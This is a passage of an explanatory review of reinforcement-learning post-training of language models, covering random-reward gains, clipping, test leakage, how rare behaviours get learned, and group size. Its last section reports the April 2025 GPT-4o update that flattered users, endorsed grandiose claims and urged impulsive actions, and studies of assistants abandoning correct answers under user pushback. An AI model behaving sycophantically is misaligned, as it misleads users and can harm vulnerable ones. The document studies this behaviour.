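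| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip for every response) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers took questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded responses that gave that answer. These responses may still contain mostly sound reasoning, which could explain part of the gain. This explanation doesn't apply to the coin-flip reward, which doesn't depend on the content of the response.

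The results did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards. The gains also shrank on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data. Correct rewards clearly did better there, and the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues looked for a behaviour that might explain the difference between model families. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It wrote a short program, predicted the output and used that prediction in the rest of its answer. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Most of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% within 15 steps, and random rewards raised it more slowly,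 to 95.6%.

If each style had kept its original accuracy, that last shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, less than half of the gain from random rewards. The habit is therefore only part of the explanation, and further experiments support this. Making the model begin by saying it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. A reward for boxed answers stopped working when the researchers withheld it from answers containing Python. But the wrong-answer reward raised MATH-500 scores just as much without Python as with it.

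Not every model did better with code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% without it. Several of the rewards, including the one for wrong answers, made this model use code less often, and nearly all of its improvement came from problems where it switched from code to prose.

### How noise can favour likely tokens

Under random rewards, a response is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average. The proposed reason they do not is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO and PPO. These algorithms often make several updates from one batch of responses. For each token, they track the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once the ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, they ignore any update that would push it further out but still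 apply updates that push it back.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6. It can drift out at either end, and the corrections roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, this token can leave the band only at the bottom, so it is only ever corrected upwards. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely tend to become even more likely.

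Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the software, and in the other two ways they made only one update per batch, so that no ratio could leave the band. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps. Without clipping, accuracy rose with some random seeds and fell with others. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but gave clipping as the explanation in the revised version of February 2026.

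Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and argue that it is not a meaningful learning signal. They say clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which alone does not guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers, so the gains are harder to attribute to a peculiarity of Qwen-Math. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers measured them.

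The starting score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, describes a prompt unrelated to the task that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without its official chat template, and that most of its apparent gain from RL only brought it back to that level. Part of what RL amplified may have been a way of answering that a better prompt would also have brought out.

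### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model reproduced the missing text for none of the problems, and its accuracy on the truncated questions fell to 2%. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, in many cases probably with their solutions.

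They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This supports their view that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. However, the experiment changed the type of problem and the reward as well as removing possible leakage. The problems were long calculations with awkward decimals, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

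*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further by linking particular layers of the network to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. Its tests treat questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards. That assumption is risky, because the model could also have started getting a question right by switching to a better method.

Memorisation does not easily explain everything Shao and colleagues saw. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they replaced the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. It stopped using code when they gave the same problems a different story, so its use of code depended on familiar wording. The model may well have learned both the answers and a style of solution from the same pretraining pages. Either would be a pre-existing behaviour, and making it more frequent would raise the model's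 score without improving its mathematics.

### Changing the starting probability

Comparisons between model families can't isolate the effect of a behaviour's starting probability, because the families differ in many other ways. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed that probability directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used SFT to make a film quotation about a box of chocolates more common in one copy of each model and to suppress it in another. RL then rewarded only responses that contained the whole quotation.

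| Model | Unmodified: before and after RL | With extra SFT: before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |

All four suppressed copies began at 0.00% in 10,000 samples and stayed there.

These numbers differ sharply from the ideal optimum under a KL penalty, where the odds of a rewarded behaviour rise by the same factor whatever the starting odds. In Qwen3-1.7B, the odds rose about 465-fold from the higher starting point but only 23-fold from the lower one, where fewer samples earned a reward.

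Clay and colleagues then made the reward more informative. With partial credit for text close to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved 3.92% of the time. Its success rate rose to 10.2% when only the correct answer was rewarded, and to 92.2% when another language model gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate steps.

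They take this as evidence that RL can teach behaviours the base model almost never shows, if the reward is detailed enough. The AIME result is weaker evidence than it seems, because at a success rate of 3.92%, a group of eight samples contains a correct answer 27% of the time, so RL regularly had correct answers to reinforce. The list of five steps also gave training information about how to solve this problem. In the copy where SFT had suppressed the answer to 0%, the detailed reward taught some of the steps, but the final answer never appeared in the 128 test samples.

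The same paper offers a reason why random rewards help some models and harm others. Training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations barely improved its score on one mathematics benchmark and lowered its score on another. An OLMo 3 model trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts became slightly more predictable, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed. All of its scores collapsed when the training prompts were varied.

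Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do on those prompts, and this helps only if that tendency is usually right. The comparison does not separate the effect of prompt variety from that of repetition, because the narrow sets were also much smaller and the model saw each prompt far more often.

### New strategies from familiar steps

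Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged RL can do this for some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. With an ordinary language model, though, it is hard to know whether a solution was absent, extremely rare or somewhere in the pretraining data.

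Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small formal language. Its rules replace a symbol with a string of symbols, or a string with a symbol. If *ae* can become *c*, and *bc* can become *a*, then *bae* can be reduced to *a* in two steps. They pretrained a model on chains of these single steps, then used RL to train it to reduce long strings to a target symbol, rewarding only well-formed outputs that ended with that symbol.

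The model had to finish within 256 tokens, which was too few for step-by-step solutions to the harder problems. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts. It had started to combine several steps into one, such as going from *bae* straight to *a*. Pretraining contained no examples of these shortcuts as single actions. The shortcuts overtook ordinary steps after about 12,500 training iterations, and by the end the model was mostly reusing ones it had found earlier.

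When RL amplifies rare steps by rewarding them individually, it can produce complete solutions that were practically absent before. Suppose a hard problem requires three shortcuts and the base model takes each with a probability of 1%. The full solution then has a probability of one in a million, and 1,024 attempts would almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems rewards each shortcut separately and raises its probability to 90%, the full solution appears in 73% of attempts.

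RL did this better than rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on successful outputs. The advantage formula explains why. Take a group of $G$ answers of which $n$ are correct, and suppose a certain kind of step appears in $k_+$ correct answers and $k_-$ wrong ones. Before rescaling, each correct answer has an advantage of $1-n/G$ and each wrong one $-n/G$. The total push on the step is

$$k_+\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)-k_-\frac{n}{G}=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}\left(\frac{k_+}{n}-\frac{k_-}{G-n}\right).$$

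GRPO's net push on a reasoning step is positive only if the step is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two correct answers and five of six wrong ones, the net push is −0.5, so GRPO suppresses it. Rejection fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy the correct answers, including any invalid shortcuts in them. In the experiments, it accumulated many more invalid steps than RL.

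Pretraining still determined what the model could learn through RL. When the pretraining data contained few consecutive reductions, the model never reliably developed the shortcuts. Adding more isolated reductions did not help, even when their total number matched that of a successful version.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first used SFT to teach it single steps in an invented notation. The resulting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used a type of shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

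These results are the clearest counterexample to the claim that RL only finds solutions the base model would produce with enough samples. But the token limit kept the base model from solving the hard problems. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of them one step at a time. The experiments therefore show that RL can discover more compact methods, but they provide less evidence about problems that need an unfamiliar idea.

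### Where the probability goes in chess

Pass@k measures only whether any of k sampled answers is correct. In chess, researchers can also estimate the model's probability for each possible move, because a position has a limited number of legal moves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained several of them by RL on puzzles with a single correct line.

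On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked first, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This mixture helps explain why pass@1 improved throughout while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL had simply sharpened the whole distribution, as lowering the sampling temperature would. Sharpening described the average trend but fitted individual positions poorly.

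RL changes the model's preferences by making unlikely moves more likely, but this does not prove that the model has gained a new ability, since even a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples. Performance after RL also depended heavily on pretraining. Models that had learned to predict human moves better did better on puzzles after the same amount of RL.

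### When the skills are there but no attempt succeeds

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that much of the disagreement comes from studying base models in different states. If a model already produces complete solutions occasionally, RL should mainly raise pass@1. If it has all the necessary skills but never combines them successfully, RL could raise pass@k as well. A model that lacks one of the skills needs other training before RL.

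Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds. Qu gave copies of the same model different SFT before RL. The results for Qwen3-1.7B follow.

| Preparation | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
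|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model performed both operations perfectly but never completed a sequence that combined them, so it received no reward and RL did not help. After training on a hundred combined examples, it began to receive rewards, and RL greatly increased both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts before RL, so RL mainly improved pass@1. Testing only this last copy would have produced a pattern much closer to the one Yue and colleagues describe.

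A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters appeared to be an exception. It too could perform both operations separately but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Its training logs showed that, before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That may be as little as one success in about 20,000 samples, but it was enough for RL to build on. A test set of ordinary size can easily miss successes that rare.

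Testing each skill separately proved less useful. Some copies that had seen the second operation only inside combined examples failed almost every direct test of it, but still used it correctly in some full solutions and improved under RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that testing skills separately predicts the effect of RL better than counting complete solutions does.

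## A puzzle world with a rare correct action: when reinforcement learning finds it

Qu's Gemma model improved under RL although it had solved its training problems perhaps once in 20,000 attempts. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes RL needs before it picks up a rare behaviour. They used an artificial world, for which they wrote all the pretraining data and could calculate the best action at every point.

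### The locked-chest game

The model plays short text puzzles in which obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit of a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, and one of them is the default. For the chest, the default might be a key, which normally works but fails at random 20% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, such as a hammer, always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the model can't tell from one failed attempt with the key whether the lock has changed.

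Bayes' rule gives the ideal belief. If a share $v$ of chests have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures of the key is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{v}{v+(1-v)\,0.2^k}.$$

For $v=5\%$, the belief starts at 5% and rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one try remains, using the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and using the key wins with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. The hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds $0.8/1.8$, or about 44%. An ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

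Each pretraining corpus contained 9 million games, about half a billion tokens. The scripted player in these games used Bayes' rule and switched tools with probability $\pi(k)$ after $k$ failures. After one failure, it tried the hammer 21% of the time, even though the key was still the better choice. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on this text, most of them with 10.7 million parameters. The corpus covered 39 rules, each linking an obstacle to its default tool, and the researchers used nine of them for RL and testing.

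They measured a model's tendency to switch as the probability it gave the hammer divided by the combined probability of the hammer and the key. They calculated this from the token probabilities, which let them measure actions far too rare to turn up in samples.

### When the right action is common

Before RL, the models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player did. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within four to seven moves. The limit had to be tight because nearly every attempt would have succeeded within the 20 moves allowed in the pretraining games, leaving GRPO with little difference in reward to learn from.

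| Rule | Failures so far | Ideal belief | Hammer before RL | Hammer after RL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in 5% of games | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| Changes in 5% of games | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| Changes in 30% of games | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

RL made the models switch more often where switching was the better choice and less often where it was not. It did not simply strengthen their preference for the key, as might be expected given that most of the rewarded games were won with it. On new problems, RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible player.

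However, the models became worse at expressing uncertainty. Before RL, their 56% preference for the hammer was a good estimate of the chance that the lock had changed. After RL, their 77% preference overestimated that chance, because the reward depended only on leaving the room.

### When the right action is rare

To make switching rare, the researchers added a second scripted player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, too late for a switch to matter under the move limit. The more games this late player contributed, the less often the corpus contained a switch after two failures. Across seven levels of rarity, the proportion of decisions after two failures that were switches ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. The late player did the same for all 39 rules, so the general habit of switching early also became rare.

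For each level, they ran RL on ten base models with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, giving every run the same budget of 102,400 attempts. At the most common level, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch, compared with 10 of 30 at roughly 1 in 115. None of the 90 runs at 1 in 232 and the two rarer levels learned to switch.

In those 90 runs, RL even made the switch to the hammer less likely, cutting the small probability that the base models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. In most games the lock had not changed, so only the key could win, and the updates favoured it. Wins with the hammer were too rare to offset this.

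### All nine rules or none

Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them. The same base model could succeed with one group size and fail with another, apparently by chance.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules share one pattern, trying the other tool after the default fails. The base model learned this pattern from all the obstacles together, so a win on any chest or ice wall probably strengthens the same mechanism. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers did not look inside the networks, so the shared mechanism remains a hypothesis.

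The hypothesis would also explain why intermediate results are rare. Each win makes switching more likely on every rule, which leads to further wins. If the first wins come too slowly, the updates that favour the key cancel their effect.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, also found that success on some problems led to success on others, this time in a different task. Their model had to find a path through a graph, and at first it never solved the hard version. Partial-credit rewards, incentives for variety and better ways of assigning credit did not help. Adding easier graphs to the training set did, without any change to the RL algorithm. A behaviour's success rate on one kind of problem can therefore be a poor guide to whether RL will learn it, because the rewards that teach it may come from other problems.

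### Counting groups that contain a win

A group of attempts can push the model towards the hammer only if at least one attempt switches and wins. As with pass@k, the chance of this in a group of $N$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^N$, where $q$ is the chance for a single attempt. Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, $D$. The researchers could compute $D$ from the base model before any RL. They fitted a curve to 400 runs, which simplifies to roughly

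$$P(\text{the run learns to switch})\approx 1-\exp(-0.0032\,D^{1.5}).$$

Reinforcement learning has a one-in-ten chance of finding the correct action when the expected number of successful groups is about 10, an even chance at 35, and a nine-in-ten chance at 80. The discovery threshold of 35 is therefore a midpoint, and runs above or below it can succeed or fail.

The exponent of 1.5 suggests that early successes help later ones, since it would be 1 if each successful group had its own independent chance of starting the process. If early successes do help, restarting should be harmful because it throws away early progress. The experiments confirmed this: when the researchers split a fixed budget into 1, 2, 4 or 8 separate runs from the same base model, at least one run succeeded for 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 base models, respectively.

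The count also explains why small groups did better. Large groups often contain several wins, and the extra ones add little. With a 1% chance of a win per attempt, a group of 4 contains at least one win 3.9% of the time, and a group of 256 does 92% of the time. If every problem could be won by switching, reaching 35 successful groups would take about 3,600 attempts in groups of 4 but 9,700 in groups of 256.

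The difference is larger in the actual game. Only 5% of the locks have changed, and only half of those games allow enough moves to switch after two failures, so switching can succeed on about one problem in 40. With 102,400 attempts, a run has about 640 groups of 4 on these problems, or 10 groups of 256. The expected number of successful groups is as follows.

| Chance that one attempt switches and wins | Groups of 4 | Groups of 256 |
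|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 25 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 119 | 10 |

At 1%, the fitted curve gives a 34% chance of learning to switch with small groups and a 9% chance with large groups. Even with a much better base model, the large groups could not get past about 10 successes. In the experiments at the most common level, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 and 16 each, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. The advantage of small groups disappears when wins are so rare that even a large group seldom contains one.

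Repeating problems also helps. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, still in groups of 256, all 10 runs succeeded instead of 1. Each repeat produces a new group, giving another chance of a win. With groups of 4, repetition helped more than the count predicts. Showing each problem 64 times instead of once, with the number of groups fixed, raised successes from 6 to 10 out of 10. The count uses the base model's chance of winning, but the model's chance grew faster on problems it had practised.

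### Rarity as a matter of budget

When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, all 30 runs had failed to learn it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried again with four and eight times the budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, which shows that the earlier failures were not final. The fitted curve gives 15.1, but this close match is not an independent test, because the 400 runs used to fit the curve apparently included these 20.

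The original budget of 200 steps was occasionally enough. The eight restarts from each of the ten base models used that budget and the same level of rarity. At least one restart succeeded for three of the models, so at least 3 of the 80 runs learned the switch. Failed runs could usually still learn it with more training. When the researchers continued 30 of them, 21 succeeded.

A behaviour that seems absent from a base model may therefore just be too rare for the planned amount of training. Clay and colleagues could not teach Qwen3-8B their film quotation, which never appeared in 10,000 samples, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, if 35 successful groups were enough for this model too, which nobody has tested, about 117,000 attempts in small groups would give it an even chance of learning the quotation.

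The same question applies to an independent experiment. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic stories and varied how many simple examples came from a second story setting. RL failed to carry reasoning over to that setting when these examples made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, and succeeded from about 1%. But every model had the same 200,000 RL samples, so the boundary between 0.1% and 1% could move if RL lasted longer.

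In theory, according to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a behaviour with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero under this kind of RL. Language models hardly ever give a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit is the training budget. For a switch ten times rarer than 1 in 232, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that an even chance of finding it would take about 40 times their original budget.

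Making the reward more informative can be more efficient than making more attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models learned to solve families of programming problems they had never solved in their initial attempts, after training that began with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. The improvement was sudden. But partial credit is not always enough. In the film-quotation experiment, it raised Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to only 7.0%.

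### Group size in larger models

Experiments with larger models only partly support the advice to use small groups. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 on a 1-billion-parameter model. Both sizes reached similar final accuracy, but groups of 5 needed less computation, especially on hard problems.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Small groups improved fastest at first and then levelled off. The best group size rose with the budget, to as many as 512 attempts on easier problems, but it stopped rising earlier on hard ones, where large groups used many attempts on problems the model never solved. Large groups also had a benefit that the count does not include: they spread progress more evenly, and updates from some problems less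 often left others unsolved.

Group size also affects rare solutions that RL could lose. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and uses one particular rare method in 1% of its attempts. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers but no example of the rare method. If $\mu$ is the chance of any correct answer and $\tau$ the chance of the rare one, this probability is

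$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

In this example, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but no use of the rare method is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 73% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Such a group produces an update that tends to strengthen the common methods and weaken the rare one. Groups of 2 often avoid this only because both answers are right or both are wrong, which produces no update.

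Training runs on Qwen2.5-7B followed a similar pattern. Average pass@256 on mathematics was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. Pass@1 rose from 36.2% with the smallest groups to 39.2% with the largest. *BroRL* (2025) uses related reasoning to argue for very large groups, which leave fewer correct answers unsampled.

These results are consistent with the count, which concerns whether RL starts to learn a rare behaviour within a fixed budget. A developer with plenty of compute may care more about the model's final performance and how many alternative solutions it keeps.

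### From toy models to real ones

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the puzzle world's training recipe in twelve ways, including model sizes of 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, and did 910 runs, including some with the standard recipe. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted the outcomes better than the number of winning attempts or distinct problems. The threshold varied with some of these changes. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong KL penalty required about one and a half times as many, but model size made no detectable difference.

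The number 35 should not be applied to other models. A curve fitted to all the settings but one predicted the missing setting only if that setting lay between others the researchers had tried. It failed for new model sizes, even within the narrow range they tested, and a 7-billion-parameter model is more than 80 times larger than the largest one they trained.

The role of chance seems more likely to carry over to language models. Bansal and colleagues applied RL to an early checkpoint of their 1-billion-parameter model, saved after 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics improved substantially with one random seed and barely with another, although the training rewards looked almost identical. This sensitivity to the seed had disappeared by 10 billion tokens. A single failed run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence that RL cannot teach a behaviour.

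All-or-nothing learning may be more specific to the puzzle world, where one simple habit solves all nine rules. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B on hard mathematics problems and also saw abrupt changes, but individual problems went from unsolved to solved at different times. They also got a training signal from groups in which every answer was wrong. Their method penalises wrong answers more heavily when the model was especially uncertain near the beginning, because such answers were more common on problems it was about to solve. This raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025. Standard GRPO with all-or-nothing rewards needs a winning attempt in each useful group, but other methods can relax this requirement.

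*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that pass@1024 rose early in the RL training of a trillion-parameter model and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving. This is compatible with RL first finding rare solutions and then, over a longer period, making them reliable. The result does not test the count, because that would require an estimate of how often those solutions occurred before RL.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran an initial test on OLMo-3-7B, a model with natural pretraining. They rewrote the game as a chat and measured single decisions at four stages of the model's development. After one failure, the final model switched tools 95% of the time when the link between obstacle and default tool was weak, and 74% of the time when it was strong. Across the nine rules, the rank correlation between link strength and switching was −0.97. Some of this difference existed before any failure,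 when the model was already less likely to abandon a strongly linked tool.

The researchers could not run RL on OLMo-3-7B because it won only 60% of games in which the default tool worked. Nearly all its losses came from replies that were not valid actions. The researchers' count therefore remains untested on a model pretrained on natural text. It would also be harder to compute for behaviours in ordinary language, which can take countless forms. The puzzle has a short list of legal actions whose probabilities the researchers could read directly. For a behaviour in ordinary language, developers would usually have to estimate its frequency by sampling, which works poorly when the behaviour is rare.

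## The ChatGPT update that flattered users

The experiments described so far mostly used rewards that a program can check. Developers of a general chatbot also need a way to judge whether advice is good or a tone is right, and they often use people's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the new version, which had been flattering users.

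### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides praising users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In Lambert's example, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful". By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

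OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

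A modest shift in weights could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a candid one, and the user-feedback reward scores it 0.3 higher. If user feedback makes up 30% of the total, flattery loses 0.05. At 40% it breaks even, and at 50% it gains 0.05. Under the ideal KL optimum with $b=0.05$, flattery that starts at 20% of answers would end at 8%, 20% or 40%. (These numbers are invented, since neither account gives the real weights.)

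OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but neither account reports how much flattery each one added. Lambert goes further than OpenAI and concludes that the user ratings overpowered the primary reward. He bases this on the intuition that RL always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. The company released the update based on the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test measured much the same short-term approval that the new reward encouraged.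 It was therefore unlikely to show that approval had become a poor guide to the model's quality.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to steer models explicitly away from sycophancy.

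### Flattery before the update

OpenAI's remark that the primary reward had held sycophancy in check implies that the tendency already existed. Two years earlier, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had documented it in five other assistants, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants rated the same poem or argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

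Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 human choices between pairs of answers. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers to score highly on the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

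Many later papers nevertheless named preference training as the source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by measuring sycophancy in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The scores below are averages over the three models.

| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
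| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The opinion test offers two options, so a model choosing at random would side with the user about half the time. The base models did so 72% of the time, which is already a clear lean towards agreement. The first row is harder to interpret, because a base model that drops a correct answer may be inconsistent rather than deferential.

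SFT caused most of the later increase. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest late increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's opinion score rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during RL with checkable rewards. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT, although this is only a correlation.

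These results show where sycophancy arises in three published training recipes. They don't rule out that user ratings contributed to it in the April update, where OpenAI added them to a model that already had the trait. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on what ratings reward. They graded how far answers validated the user in three sets of human preferences. The preferred answer was more validating than its rival more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

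Much of this preference was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena probably most resembles ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, since its users judge answers to their own questions.

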